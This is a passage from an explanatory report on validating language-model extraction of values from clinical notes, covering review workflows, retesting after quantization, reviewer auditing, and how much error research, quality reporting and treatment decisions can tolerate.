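4. Store the passage that supports each value next to it, in the original words. A reviewer can then see that the note says "MS" or "father had a heart attack at 50" without searching the record. For a "no", the model may have no passage to quote, so missed cases need a separate search.
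5. Send timing fields and fields that require clinical interpretation to a person, along with any value that changes when the question is repeated or reworded. Use the model's confidence to choose cases only after testing its calibration on that field.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the hospital's note templates.

The last step applies even to changes that seem technical. Saukkoriipi and colleagues stored their models' weights with fewer bits so that the models would run on cheaper computers. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1% with 4-bit storage, but to 65.1% with 8-bit storage. The larger drop would have been hard to predict from the settings alone, because 8-bit storage normally loses less information than 4-bit storage.

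The people who check the values need testing too. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited output with the signed version to find the errors that reviewers left in, because the number of edits doesn't show how many they missed. A hospital could also mix a few known errors into the values awaiting review and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Research, quality reporting and treatment

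How much error is acceptable depends on what the data are for. Research can often tolerate the most. A team that wants to know how common a symptom is can correct the total if it has measured the error rates and reports the added uncertainty. A team that needs patients for a study can use the model as a first filter. In the example above, staff would read 971 flagged records instead of 10,000 and find 430 of the 500 patients. But the 70 missed patients may be unusual if their doctors described the symptom indirectly, and the study would then under-represent such cases.

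Researchers also look for links between extracted features, and errors can distort these links in ways that a corrected total would not reveal. If the model records false positives at the same rate in treated and untreated patients, a real difference between the groups will usually look smaller than it is. If the rates differ, the data can show a difference that does not exist.

Quality reporting tolerates less error because it compares hospitals or tracks one hospital over time. A uniform error rate may leave the ranking intact, but the two hospitals in the example would look very different for no medical reason. Within one hospital, a new note template could similarly look like a sudden decline in care. There is still a good case for automation, because the alternative is often to measure very little. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*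 (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) describes the time needed to read clinical text by hand as a substantial limit on such work. A hospital could let a model read every record and have people check a random sample each month.

A low average error rate is not enough for treatment decisions, because each wrong value affects a particular patient. With a precision of 44%, more than half of the patients flagged for a drug allergy would not have one, and some might go without the best drug. The 14% of allergies that the model missed would be more dangerous. Testing alone can't easily rule out such errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one value in 1,000 is wrong, a tester would need to check about 3,000 values and find no errors. A clinician should therefore confirm any extracted value in the original record before acting on it, and not take a blank field as proof that the patient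 has no allergy.
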